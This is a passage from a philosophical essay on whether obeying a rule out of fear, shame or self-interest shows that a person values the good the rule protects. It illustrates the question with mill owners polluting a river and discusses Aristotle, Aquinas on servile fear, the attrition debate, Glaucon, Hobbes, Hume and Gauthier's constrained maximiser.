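The claim about the employer is true in the pure case, where she has no fondness for her workers. Even then, if filters became too expensive while she still needed the villagers, she would be sorry to see them fall ill. But she wouldn't regret losing something that was no longer any use to her. Similarly, Candace may search for the ring for weeks because nothing could replace it, but she would stop caring about it if her partner did.

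The general claim about valuing is harder to defend. Some of its appeal comes from the thought that if we truly value a thing, we will go on valuing it whatever else changes. Heirlooms are a counterexample. Suppose a man treasures a clock for its own sake because his grandmother made it, and then learns that it came from a factory. He may give it away without regret, but that doesn't show he had valued it only as a means. Even the best kind of friendship has a condition. Aristotle says that good people who wish each other well for their own sakes stay friends as long as they are good.

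The pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation is a more complicated example. *Rethinking intrinsic value* (Kagan, 1998) argues that a thing's value for its own sake can depend partly on its relations to other things, and even on its usefulness. Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it, although that use is long over. This fits the claim that people don't drop what they value when it stops being useful. But if historians discovered that Lincoln had signed with a different pen, its admirers would probably lose interest in this one. That wouldn't suggest that they had valued it as a means, as it would if they lost interest because the pen was no longer useful.

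Korsgaard's distinction between final and intrinsic value helps to explain why these are easy to confuse. If we treat final and intrinsic value as the same, we will take anything whose value depends on something else to be a mere means. She warns against inferring that a thing is a mere means to pleasure because its goodness depends on its being pleasant. Her best-known example is a mink coat. Its value depends on facts outside it, since nobody would care about coats if people didn't feel the cold. But someone who has always wanted a mink coat won't exchange it for a plastic parka that keeps out the cold better.

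Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, consider the objection that people value such things only as a means. For example, an admirer of Princess Diana might value a dress that belonged to her merely as a way of feeling connected to her. They reply that the wish for a connection may help cause the admirer's attitude without being what the attitude is about. Similarly, the benevolent owner may have come to care about the villagers because she once depended on their work, and may now care about them for their own sakes.

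Tucker makes the same objection to the pen, the dress and the coat as to the enamelled frying pan. He counts the sentimental value of such things as neither value as a means nor value as an end. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) also allows a third possibility, but in how people value things. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, but not for any effect the ring has. Tenen recognises only two broad kinds of valuing. Tenen's account implies that Rudolph values the ring for its own sake if his reason is simply that it is a token of his marriage, and not that he wants it to do anything for the marriage. This dispute does not affect the employer's case, because she wants the villagers' health for its effects.

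A defender of the argument could still try to show that the clock is not a counterexample. In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker considers a friendship that is good only if it makes both friends happy, and says that the happy friendship is then good as an end, not the friendship alone. Similarly, the man may never have valued the clock as such. He valued having a clock that his grandmother had made, and he would still value that. But then we can also say that the employer values having healthy workers for as long as she needs workers, and that she still values that when the machines arrive. This defence of the general claim therefore makes the claim about the employer false.

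A simpler weakness of the argument is that valuing a thing as a means is a real way of valuing it. The general claim is plausible if it is about valuing a thing for its own sake, at least for things that matter as much as people's health. But then the argument shows only that the employer doesn't value the villagers' health for its own sake, which was part of her description from the start. To show that she doesn't value it at all, the general claim must also cover valuing as a means. There is no reason to accept that broader claim, because we should expect someone who valued a thing as a means to give it up once it stopped serving its end.

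Someone might answer, with Aristotle, that the employer values only her profit. Cox (2020) discusses a widely held view that wanting a means consists, at least partly, in wanting the end and believing that the means will help bring it about. On that view, her desire for healthy villagers might seem to be just her desire for profit plus a belief about sickness. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the desire is unreal, any more than a wall is unreal because it consists of bricks. Tenen's account also requires the employer to be disposed to treat it as a reason. When the well goes bad, that disposition leads her to pay for a new one, whereas the fearful owner, who also wants money, leaves the villagers to drink from the old well.

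## Fear for a good and fear of a penalty

The fearful owner's indifference to the old well is easy to miss on an ordinary day, because she talks much as the benevolent owner does. Both say they are afraid of a spill and want to avoid harm or loss, but the benevolent owner means harm to the villagers, while the fearful owner means a loss to herself. We can't tell what an owner values just from hearing that she "wishes to avoid harm or loss".

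English partly marks the difference with prepositions. A father on a cliff path is afraid of the drop and afraid for his daughter. "Of" introduces the threat, and "for" introduces what he might lose. Fear of a penalty has both parts too, since the fearful owner is afraid of the fine and afraid for her money. Drawing on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, DeYoung (2012) similarly says in *Holy Fear* that to understand a fear, we have to keep in mind both the evil and the good it threatens. So anyone who complies out of fear values something, though it may not be the good the rule protects.

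### What a fear is for

In *Emotions and Motivation*, Helm distinguishes three objects of an emotion. The target is what the emotion is directed at. The formal object is the quality the emotion attributes to the target, such as danger in fear or offence in anger. The focus is what matters to the person and explains why the target seems dangerous or offensive. When a parent is angry with his children for tracking mud indoors, the children are the target and a clean house is the focus. For the father on the cliff path, the drop is the target and his daughter is the focus.

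On Helm's view, if something matters to you, you find it worth attending to and acting on. You don't care about having a clean house if you rarely notice the dirt or are never prepared to clean it. Emotions are part of this attention, and each one commits you to others with the same focus. The angry parent should also worry about whether the mud will come out before the guests arrive, and feel relieved when it does. If he wouldn't feel any of this, his anger was unwarranted.

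Fear for a thing is therefore part of caring about it, along with relief when the danger passes and sorrow if it is lost. An owner who cares about the villagers need not be afraid while they are safe, but she will be afraid if fever threatens them.

If the government closes the inspectorate, the fearful owner relaxes, while the benevolent owner starts to worry about what the other mills will put in the river.

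| Owner | Afraid of | Afraid for | What would end her fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful owner | A fine | Her money | The government stops inspecting mills |
| Drinker | Waste in her drinking water | Her own health | She finds another source of water |
| Employer | Sickness among her workers | Her profit, and their health as a means to it | Machines replace the workers |
| Benevolent owner | Sickness in the village | The villagers | The villagers are out of danger |

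People can describe their fears in misleading ways. During an outbreak of fever, the fearful owner might truthfully say she is afraid that more villagers will fall ill, but she is worried that a doctor will trace the illness to her pipe. When the doctor blames a tannery upstream instead, she stops worrying, although the villagers are no better. She feared more illness only because it might be traced to her, not because she was afraid for the villagers.

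The employer is afraid for her workers, but only because she needs them. So fear for a thing is a sign that a person values it, either for its own sake or as a means. Fear of what will happen to oneself is not necessarily a sign of valuing anything else.

The difference matters most after an accident. If a tank bursts at night and only its owner knows, a benevolent owner has a reason to wake the village even if she is fined for it. A fearful owner has a reason to keep quiet, because a report could lead to a fine, so someone who obeys the rule very anxiously may be the least likely to warn anyone when she has broken it.

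### Shame and compulsion in battle

Some people obey because they fear disgrace, which seems better than fearing a fine. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says it is right and noble to fear disgrace, and that someone who doesn't is shameless.

Aristotle ranks soldiers who all hold their ground by their reasons for doing so. A truly brave man faces death in battle because it is noble to do so and base not to. Citizen-soldiers come closest to him. They face danger because of legal penalties, the reproaches they would suffer and the honours they can win, and Aristotle attributes their conduct to shame and a desire for honour, which is noble. Troops whose rulers compel them to fight rank lower because they act from fear rather than shame, and are trying to avoid pain rather than disgrace. His examples include Hector's threat to leave shirkers to the dogs, and commanders who beat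 men for retreating or line them up with trenches behind them.

Legal penalties make this ranking less clear. A citizen who stays at his post only because the law would punish him for leaving seems to belong with the compelled troops. In *Courage and Shame*, Roochnik (2015) finds that motive unimpressive for this reason, and thinks the citizens come close to courage because of their concern for honour.

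One reason to rank shame above fear of a beating is that disgrace hurts a soldier only if he cares what others think of him, whereas a beating hurts whatever he thinks about running away. Disgrace hurts most if he agrees with the others that running away is base. Roochnik draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that a person can feel shame before an imagined onlooker whose reactions he would respect. So an ashamed soldier may himself hold the standard by which others would condemn him.

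Shame can also be stronger than the fear of death. Aristotle says that citizens die at their posts because they think it disgraceful to run, while professional soldiers, who fear death more than disgrace, are the first to run when the enemy outnumbers them.

Even so, acting from shame is not yet courage. Roochnik finds two reasons for this in Aristotle. Shame is more a passing feeling than a settled state of character, and it suits the young, who are still guided by what others think of them. A mature and good person would never willingly do anything shameful. Similarly, an owner might be horrified at the thought of a newspaper calling her a poisoner. If she is worried about more than sales, she probably accepts that poisoning people is wrong, but she may still care more about her reputation than about the villagers.

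It is unclear whether even Aristotle's brave man values the good his courage serves, such as the safety of his city. Terence Irwin thinks that Aristotle uses "noble" in moral contexts to mean what is right and benefits others. A passage in the *Rhetoric* supports him by calling it noble to act for one's city while neglecting one's own interest. Roochnik disagrees. He thinks the brave man stays at his post because leaving would betray who he is, and he wants to be a coherent, well-ordered person in his own eyes. If Roochnik is right, the city's safety could be a by-product even for the best soldier, just as the villagers' health can be for the dutiful owner. Aristotle's ranking would then reflect how far each soldier has made the standard his own, rather than how much he cares about the people he defends.

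### Aquinas on the fear of God

Christian theologians faced a similar question about believers who obey God because they fear hell. Some passages of scripture praise the fear of the Lord, while others say that mature love drives fear out. Church Life Journal's *Fear in the Confessional* explains that Augustine dealt with this by distinguishing fear of punishment, which fades as love grows, from "chaste fear", which remains alongside love.

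Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, divides fear more finely, according to what a person fears and whether the fear turns her towards God or away from him:

- Worldly fear turns her away from God, as when she does wrong to save her property or her life.
- Servile fear turns her towards God because she is afraid of punishment.
- Filial fear turns her towards God because she is afraid of doing wrong, as a child fears to offend a father.
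- Initial fear turns her towards God for both reasons, though punishment is the lesser one.

The fearful owner's fear is servile rather than worldly, even though she is worried about money. Aquinas says that when a ruler punishes people to keep them from sin, fear of the ruler is servile or initial.

Filial fear differs somewhat from the benevolent owner's fear. The owner is afraid for the villagers because waste can harm them. Nothing can harm God, so a believer can't be afraid for him in that way, but she can fear offending him and being separated from him. The closest parallel at the mill is an owner who dreads wronging the villagers.

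Aquinas then asks whether servile fear is good. He starts from an objection that goes back to Augustine: if someone does a good deed out of fear, the deed is good, but he doesn't do it well. Aquinas's reply runs roughly as follows:

1. A slave acts as though something outside him were moving him, while someone who acts from love follows his own inclination. Servility is therefore opposed to love, and it is bad.
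2. If servility were essential to the fear of punishment, this fear would always be bad.
3. But what a person fears determines which kind of fear she has, and here she fears punishment.
4. She may fear punishment as the greatest evil, because she loves her own good above everything else. Or she may fear it as a lesser evil, because she loves God more.
5. So servility isn't essential to the fear of punishment. The fear is good in substance, and only its servility is bad.

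The argument shows only that fear of punishment need not be bad. To show that it is good, Aquinas relies partly on an authority who says that this fear comes from the Holy Spirit. He also thinks that it prepares people for wisdom by making them give up sin. He takes the objection to be about a man who "loves not justice, and fears nothing but the punishment". On this view, the man is at fault for not loving justice, rather than for fearing punishment.

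Aquinas also explains how fear of punishment can exist alongside love. Punishment damages a person's own good, so fear of it comes from self-love. But self-love conflicts with the love of God only if someone makes her own good her ultimate end. Otherwise it resembles the affection people have for a relative or a useful neighbour, which need not conflict with a higher love. By the same reasoning, dreading the fine does not make a benevolent owner less benevolent.

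To tell whether someone fears punishment as the greatest evil, we can imagine a penalty for doing the right thing. This is a better test than how strong the fear feels, because people who are terrified of the dentist still go when they need to. Suppose a corrupt official threatens to ruin the mill unless its owner lets his brother discharge waste through her pipe. She will comply if ruin is the greatest evil she can think of, but if she loves justice more, she will refuse even if she is afraid. Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that no fear should drive us to do certain things. By Aquinas's definition, an owner who gives in has worldly fear, though she may have been just as attached to her money when that attachment made her obey the law.

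He is harsher about what he calls mercenary love, which is loving God for the sake of worldly goods, and says it is always bad. The difference makes sense because someone who fears punishment may also love God for his own sake, whereas someone whose love is mercenary treats God as a means. Similarly, the fearful owner's motive leaves open how she regards the villagers, while the employer treats their health as a means to profit. The villagers might still prefer the employer, since she would at least pay for a new well.

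### Fear that only stops the hand

Aquinas asked what a fearful person loves most, but we can also ask what she still wants to do. New Advent's *Attrition or Imperfect Contrition*, an encyclopedia article from 1907, distinguishes two kinds of fear. Fear that is *servilis* affects a person's will and heart. Fear that is *serviliter servilis*, or "slavishly servile", keeps her from committing a sin but leaves her fond of it and willing to commit it.

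William de Lancea described the second state, though he called it simply servile fear. The notes to *Fear (Timor)*, Dallas Medieval Texts' translation of a medieval entry on fear, quote his Latin. The person he describes avoids sin because he fears hell, but is willing to sin if he can get away with it. He would even like there to be no justice, so that he could sin. At the mill, this would be an owner who keeps her old waste pipe in good repair and lobbies the government to close the inspectorate.

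The same entry draws on a sermon in which Augustine compares such people to a wolf. The wolf comes to a sheepfold to kill, but leaves without a sheep because the shepherds are awake and the dogs are barking. It trembles both coming and going, and it is still a wolf when it leaves. Augustine says that God examines the heart and not the hand. If a man avoids evil because he is afraid of hell, Augustine is glad of the man's faith in God's judgement but still fears his malice.

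Fear may remove a desire as well as restrain it. A man whose doctor tells him that his favourite mushrooms will kill him may go on craving them and refuse them with regret, or he may lose his appetite for them and feel sick at the sight of them. The same fear could produce either response, but in the second case he no longer has to restrain himself. Similarly, a large fine might frighten an owner so much that she stops thinking of dumping as an option. She seals the old pipe and rebuilds the factory around the filter.

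The owner who has sealed her pipe might unseal it if the law changed, but that doesn't show that she still wants to dump waste. "She would dump waste if nobody punished it" can mean that she wants to dump now and only the penalty stops her, as the dogs stop the wolf. It can also mean that she has no such wish now but would form one if the penalty disappeared. Most people would steal bread if they were starving, but that doesn't mean they want to steal it when they are well fed. So the owner is not like the wolf, even if she would act badly with the ring of Gyges, which in Plato's story makes its wearer invisible. Her change of heart still involves no concern for the villagers.

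### Repenting for fear of hell

This distinction became important in a long dispute about confession. Catholics who confess their sins to a priest are forgiven only if they are sorry for them. Theologians came to call this sorrow contrition when it comes from love of God, and attrition, or imperfect contrition, when it comes from something else, such as fear of hell. Many people who confessed were presumably thinking more about hell than about God, so it mattered a great deal whether attrition was enough for forgiveness.

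The article *Contrition* credits the first explicit comparison of attrition and contrition to Alan of Lille, who died in 1202. Thirteenth-century theologians treated attrition as an unfinished stage on the way to contrition. They asked mainly how completely a person had broken with sin and whether the love of God had shaped her sorrow. Later thinkers, including William of Ockham and Gabriel Biel, instead defined the two by motive, as different kinds of sorrow, with attrition coming from fear and contrition from love.

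We can judge a mill owner's compliance by why she first stopped dumping or by how completely she has given it up. These judgments can differ. An owner who first stopped out of fear may give up dumping completely, while one who speaks sincerely of the villagers' welfare may still dump on bad days. *Contrition* makes a similar point about repentance, which can include love as a motive without being truly shaped by it.

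The Protestant Reformers thought that repentance from fear was worthless and even made a man a hypocrite. Martin Luther called it "gallows-repentance". A robber on the scaffold may weep and say that he is sorry, but regret only that he is about to be hanged. According to Church Life Journal, Lutherans in particular also saw such fear as fundamentally opposed to the trust in God's promise that brings salvation.

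The Council of Trent, where the Catholic Church answered the Reformers, addressed this question at its fourteenth session. In the text New Advent quotes, the Council says that attrition, a kind of sorrow for sin, commonly comes from considering how ugly sin is or from fearing hell and punishment. If this sorrow "excludes the wish to sin" and includes the hope of pardon, it is a gift of God and doesn't make a man a hypocrite or a greater sinner. It is also an impulse of the Holy Spirit, who moves the penitent but does not yet dwell in him. Attrition can't make him righteous without the sacrament, but it prepares him to receive God's grace there. The Council's example is the people of Nineveh, whom Jonah frightened into a repentance that won them mercy.

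Trent's condition answers much of the charge of hypocrisy. If the robber tells the priest that he will never steal again while planning to do so if the rope breaks, he is a hypocrite, and the Council would agree that his repentance isn't good enough. But if he has truly given up stealing, he isn't pretending when he says so, even though the rope first made him think about it. He would be a hypocrite only if he claimed more, such as grief for the people he had robbed. Likewise, an owner who has sealed her pipe can honestly promise not to dump waste, though it would be dishonest to advertise that she loves the village.

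Scholars disagree about how much the Council of Trent settled. *Contrition* says that the Council deliberately avoided taking sides between Catholic schools, and so left open whether attrition prepares a person for grace directly or only as an earlier step. Church Life Journal says that the Council recognised attrition as sufficient for absolution. New Advent calls this the common reading, but adds that some of the bishops had insisted on perfect contrition, which may be why the final wording was less clear. It therefore seems doubtful that the text alone decides the matter.

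The followers of Cornelius Jansen, a Catholic movement of the seventeenth century, objected to fear on other grounds. They held that fear without the love of God is bad because it comes from love of oneself. Their argument has two premises:

1. Fear of punishment without love of God comes from self-love.
2. Whatever comes from self-love and not from love of God is bad.

Aquinas would accept the first premise, since he too traces fear of punishment to self-love. He would reject the second, because he thinks self-love is bad only when a person makes her own good her ultimate end. But he also says that someone without the love of God fears punishment as the greatest evil. So he and the Jansenists agree that something is badly wrong with this person, but they disagree about whether the fault lies in her fear. Aquinas thinks the fear itself is good and may help her by turning her away from sin.

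Outside theology, the second premise looks much too strong. The drinker's wish not to poison herself comes from self-love, and there is nothing wrong with it. The Jansenists are right that a purely fearful person's aims all concern herself. That is a reason to deny that she values anything else for its own sake, but not to condemn her fear.

Catholics who accepted Trent went on to argue about whether attrition must include at least the beginning of love, and if so what kind. Some required love of God for his own sake. Others thought it enough to love God because he is our own great good. This second kind of love is self-interested, but it isn't mercenary in Aquinas's sense, since the believer wants God himself and not some worldly benefit. It is more like wanting to spend an evening with a friend than like the employer's wish for healthy workers. Still others required no love, only the hope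 of pardon and a sorrow that leaves no fondness for sin.

The quarrel became so bitter that Pope Alexander VII issued a decree in May 1667. He noted that the view that no love is needed seemed more common among theologians, but he didn't rule in its favour. He forbade either side to condemn or insult the other until the Holy See decided the question, which, according to *Contrition*, it has never done.

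### The same fears without God

If we replace the love of God with concern for the villagers' health, fear of punishment can play three different roles in an owner's motives.

Fear can accompany concern, so we can't infer from an owner's fear of the fine that she doesn't value the villagers' health. Aquinas's argument for this rests only on the observation that a person can fear losing one thing and love another more, so it doesn't depend on believing in God.

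Fear can also replace concern, as it does in the fearful owner. If she still wants to dump her waste, she is like the wolf, and the villagers are safe only as long as the threat of a penalty deters her.

Fear can also change what a person wants, as when the owner seals her pipe. The debate over attrition is most useful here, because it is easy to overlook the difference between no longer wanting something bad and coming to value something good. The first is an improvement, since an owner who no longer wants to dump waste won't look for gaps in the law. But if she knows nothing about the village and feels nothing when she hears of a fever there, she doesn't value the villagers' health even as a means.

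Some theologians would have rejected this conclusion, since they held that true attrition always includes some beginning of love. Their view is more plausible for love of God than for concern about the villagers. If sin consists in turning away from God, as Aquinas thought, then giving it up looks like the start of turning back. But dumping waste doesn't consist in turning away from the villagers, because an owner can do it without ever having thought of them, and so she can also stop without thinking of them. Medieval writers did believe that habit may lead a person to do from love what she first did from fear, but that is a further change beyond complying.

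Fear may also get in the way of such a change. Juan de Polanco, the first secretary of the Jesuits, published a handbook for confessors in 1554 that went through 76 editions. According to Church Life Journal, Polanco thought fear and shame were more likely to prevent a good confession than to encourage one, and he advised priests to be kind so that people would speak openly. He recommended talk of hell mainly for penitents whose serious sins had become habits or who showed little sorrow, and for the latter he paired it with thoughts of Christ's suffering, to stir gratitude as well as fear. His view of how fear affects people may be right even if his beliefs about hell were wrong. A frightened owner has a reason to hide her burst tank, and while hiding it she is unlikely to visit the village and see what the waste has done.

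The theological case also differs from the mill because fear of one penalty, separation from God, is a sign of love. Aquinas points out that this separation is itself a punishment, and the one that people who love God dread most. Fear of an ordinary penalty can occasionally be a sign of love too. A father might keep to the speed limit because a judge has warned him that he will lose custody of his daughter if he offends again. The threat frightens him because he loves her, so his fear is evidence of that love, but not of concern for the pedestrians whom the speed limit protects.

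## Keeping rules out of lasting self-interest

Fear of a fine keeps waste out of the river only while inspectors keep coming. But an owner who hopes to do business with her neighbours for thirty years has a self-interested reason to keep her word even when nobody is checking. Some philosophers have argued that this kind of self-interest can support a real commitment to rules. Their view is harder to defend when breaking a rule would be both safe and profitable.

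### Glaucon and the ring

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon divides goods into three classes. We welcome some for themselves, such as harmless pleasures. We welcome others both for themselves and for their results, such as knowledge, sight and health. We find the rest, such as exercise, medical treatment and making money, tiresome in themselves and accept them only for their rewards.

Socrates puts justice among the goods we welcome both for themselves and for their results. Glaucon answers that most people put it in what Benjamin Jowett's *Introduction and Analysis* calls the "troublesome class", alongside medical treatment. He disagrees. According to *A Fresh Start*, a commentary on Book II, he believes that the just life is happier and wants a justification that is convincing without being too abstract. So he makes the best case he can for the other side.

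He begins with a story about how justice arose. In it, the best thing for a person is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to be wronged without being able to hit back. Most people can't count on getting away with it, so they agree not to wrong others in return for protection from being wronged. He concludes that people are just only because they lack the power to be unjust, and that this attitude is sensible because the unjust life is better.

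Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges to prove the point about power. A shepherd who works for the king of Lydia finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave the same way.

This is a prediction, not evidence, and many readers will think it false of someone they know. The story is more useful for separating the wish that people in general keep a rule from the wish to keep it oneself. If Glaucon is right about how justice arose, everyone has the first wish, because everyone wants protection, and each person obeys in exchange for it. A mill owner halfway down a river may be very glad of the rule against dumping, because it keeps the upper mills' waste out of her water. But her own filter does nothing for her water. With a ring of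 invisibility, she would switch it off and still hope that the mills upstream kept theirs running.

The commentary printed with Plato's *The Ring of Gyges* calls Glaucon's view a stalking horse for a more developed theory. It adds that Socrates also thought everyone tries to act from self-interest, but had a very different idea of what self-interest involves. Later in the *Republic*, Socrates compares justice to the health of the soul, so people who do wrong harm themselves even when nobody sees them. If he is right, the ring removes only some of a self-interested person's reasons to be just. But an owner who keeps her filter running for the good of her soul may still not care about the villagers. She values justice for its own sake, and their health could be a by-product of looking after herself.

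### The Foole and the sensible knave

Thomas Hobbes answered a similar challenge without appealing to the soul. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines a "Foole" who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make agreements and that breaking them is called injustice, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable when it serves a person's interests.

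Hobbes replies that nobody can survive alone where people live in danger from one another, so everyone needs allies. If a man breaks his agreements and thinks it reasonable to do so, no group will take him in unless its members misjudge him. They may do so, but he couldn't have foreseen it, so it was unreasonable to rely on it for his safety, even if he turns out to be lucky.

The strength of this reply depends on what the Foole stands to lose and how much he knows. If an owner would gain 10,000 by breaking an agreement and lose 200,000 if her partners found out and left her, breaking it pays on average when the chance of discovery is below 5%. Hobbes can say that people seldom know the chance is so low, and that no gain makes up for a real risk of death. But losing a partner doesn't usually endanger a mill owner's life, and owners sometimes do know that nobody will find out. *David Gauthier's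 Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) describes Hobbes's answer to the Foole as political. Hobbes didn't trust people to keep their agreements, so he argued for a sovereign strong enough to make them, which means relying again on enforcement, as with the inspector and the fine.

Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. But he thinks the wisest person follows the rule and also takes advantage of the exceptions.

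The knave is harder to answer than the Foole because he agrees with most of the rules. He wants people to respect property and keep promises, since he profits from living among people who do, but one secret theft won't make these practices collapse. So he values the practices as a means, and on most days he values his own honesty as a means too. A mill owner who reasoned this way would run her filter all year except on the one night when a flood would hide the waste she released.

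Hume admits that it is hard to convince a man who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer. If his heart doesn't rebel against it, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue. For everyone else, Hume adds that knaves who mean to cheat only moderately tend to meet a tempting opportunity, go too far and lose their reputations. Even a knave who is never found out has given up peace of mind and a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) reads this as an argument about pleasure, in which a life of modest wealth and a cultivated mind is more pleasant and safer than the knave's. Its subtitle calls Hume's defence of the just life incomplete, and *Hume's Ethics* (2023) says it is debatable whether his answer is fully satisfactory.

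Temptation can give an owner a purely selfish reason to allow herself no exceptions, if she knows that she dumps a little more each time she gets away with it. This reason doesn't apply to an unscrupulous owner with excellent self-control.

The point about peace of mind has a different weakness. A clear conscience seems to be one of the pleasures that, as Bishop Butler noted, depend on wanting something else first. The knave can't get it by being honest for the sake of the pleasure, because he would take no pleasure in honesty until he cared about it for its own sake. So Hume explains what honest people would lose by cheating, but he gives the knave no reason to become honest.

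### The constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that a knave makes a mistake even by his own standards. In his paper *Morality and Advantage*, he calls it a truism that we should all expect to be worse off if people replaced morality with prudence, even prudence "of the most enlightened kind". This puzzled him because it means morality benefits people in a way that following their own advantage can't. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he takes up the Foole's problem and tries to explain how this is possible.

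Imagine two mills on opposite banks of a river that draw boiler water from the same stretch, where waste from either mill damages the boilers of both. No law forbids dumping, so the owners agree to filter. A filter costs its owner more than it saves her in boiler repairs, but less than it saves both owners together. Each owner would therefore most like to dump while the other filters, followed by both filtering, then both dumping, and last, filtering alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each owner does better by dumping whatever the other does. Two owners who reason this way will both dump, even though each would prefer that both filter.

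If the owners expect to be neighbours for years, ordinary foresight may be enough to keep them filtering, since each can punish the other by switching off her own filter. The difficult case is the last month before both mills close for good. A straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever serves her best, will dump in that month. A constrained maximiser will filter if she expects the other owner to filter too, but she will dump if she thinks the other owner is a straightforward maximiser.

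Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers do better overall because people will cooperate with them. This requires that others can tell what sort of person they are dealing with, at least some of the time. He assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can see what they are like imperfectly but better than by guessing. His model needs three probabilities:

- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
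- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to see what he is, while he sees what she is and exploits her.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and so the probability that a randomly chosen partner is one.

Each side gets 1 for exploiting the other, u″ if both cooperate, u′ if neither does, and 0 for being exploited, where u″ is greater than u′.

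Everyone can expect u′ unless something else happens. For a constrained maximiser, there are two other possibilities. With probability *rp* she meets another of her kind and they cooperate, which gains her u″ − u′. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which loses her u′. So her expected payoff is

u′ + *rp*(u″ − u′) − (1 − *r*)*q*u′.

A straightforward maximiser gets more than u′ only when he exploits someone, which happens with probability *rq* and gains him 1 − u′. His expected payoff is

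u′ + *rq*(1 − u′).

Subtracting u′ from both and rearranging, we find that the constrained maximiser does better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − *r*)u′/[*r*(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of meeting exploiters and shrinks as they become rarer.

For the two mills, let u′ be 1/3 and u″ be 2/3, and let half the population be constrained maximisers. The first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and the second is (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/3) = 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q* for constrained maximisers to do better. If they recognise each other 80% of the time and fall victim to straightforward maximisers 20% of the time, the ratio is 4. They then expect about 0.43, and straightforward maximisers expect about 0.40. If they fall victim 30% of the time, the ratio drops to about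 2.7, and they expect about 0.42 while straightforward maximisers expect about 0.43.

With the same payoffs, the required ratio depends on how many constrained maximisers there are.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | about 2.1 |
| 100% | 2 |

So a disposition to cooperate benefits an owner in some populations and not in others. Where nearly everyone cheats, she would gain from being fair only if she were an extraordinarily good judge of character. The payoffs matter too. If cooperation were worth only 1/2 to each owner, the required ratio in an evenly divided population would rise from 3 to 6.

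The model also takes other people's dispositions as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, but concludes that it can be said to work only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, the value of *r* depends on all their choices, so nobody can take it as given when choosing.

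The knave will also ask why he shouldn't pass himself off as a constrained maximiser. If he acts well enough, he raises *q*, which shifts the formula in his favour. Gauthier answers that only a person who is "truly disposed to honesty and justice" can expect their full benefits, because only such a person is fit to be admitted to agreements that rest on trust. That is probably good advice for most of us, since we are worse actors than we think, but it doesn't answer someone who really can deceive everyone.

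Gauthier argues that constrained maximisation is the theory of rational conduct that agents should accept, and concludes from this that it is the correct theory (Darwall 2022). But a belief can be worth having without being true. If a rich eccentric offered an owner a fortune to believe that the river flows uphill, she would have reason to try to believe it, but the belief would still be false. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* Darwall cites, argued similarly that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. So even if the owner benefits from becoming disposed to filter in the last month, it may not be rational for her to filter when that month comes.

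### Fairness or only its returns

What does the constrained maximiser value once she has this disposition? Suppose it is the last month, her neighbour has already filtered, and it is her turn. Her reputation for fairness can no longer benefit her, so it seems she should drop her disposition and dump. MacIntosh (1989) argues in *Two Gauthiers?* that whether she will do so depends on what a disposition is, and that Gauthier's book supports two incompatible answers.

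The owner may filter because of a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by a hypnotist. She had good reason to acquire it, because nobody would have trusted her without it. But when her turn comes, she would rather dump, and the mechanism makes her filter anyway. MacIntosh thinks she is not acting rationally or voluntarily, and he expects her to feel "a chafing at the bit". On this reading, she doesn't value fairness. She is like Watson's man who still shrinks from divorce because of his upbringing, except that she arranged her own conditioning.

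Alternatively, the disposition may be a change in what she wants. She now prefers, for its own sake, to deal fairly with people who have the same preference, and this preference is strong enough to outweigh the cost of a month's filtering. When her turn comes, she filters because she wants to, and she has no reason to give up the preference. MacIntosh thinks this is the better view, and that it fits most of what Gauthier says. But it conflicts with Gauthier's description of morality as a constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests. An owner who has changed her preferences isn't constraining herself, because she is still doing what she most wants to do, as she was before the change.

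Peter Danielson asked MacIntosh whether a mechanism and a preference are really different, since a preference also makes people act in certain ways, whatever led them to acquire it. MacIntosh replied that what matters is whether the disposition fits with everything else the person wants. If it makes her act against the balance of her preferences, she is a slave to it, whether we call it a mechanism or a preference. This seems right, and it explains why two owners with the same spotless record could value different things.

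Near the end of his book, Gauthier says that people first see moral constraints as conditions for cooperation that benefits everyone. They then come to value taking part in shared activities that meet these conditions, and to take an interest in their fellow participants. Finally, they come to value the morality they had at first seen only as a constraint. He concludes that morality's basis in agreement doesn't imply that it is "of purely instrumental value to us".

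So on Gauthier's own account, an owner may value fairness only for its benefits when she adopts the disposition, and later value it for its own sake. Whether people can choose to acquire new ends in this way is a separate question, but two arguments against the possibility fail. Her original motive doesn't show that she still values only the benefits, since a man may join a choir to meet people and end up loving the music. Her refusal to be fair to cheats doesn't show that she values fairness only as a means, because people can value things for their own sake conditionally, as they do with family heirlooms.

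As MacIntosh points out, Gauthier also concedes that his argument has a limit, because "economic man", who cares only about his own gain, would have no reason to be fair if he had the ring of Gyges. Gauthier thinks that most of us are different because we can become attached to fairness, and that people need this capacity to honour the constraints of justice willingly.

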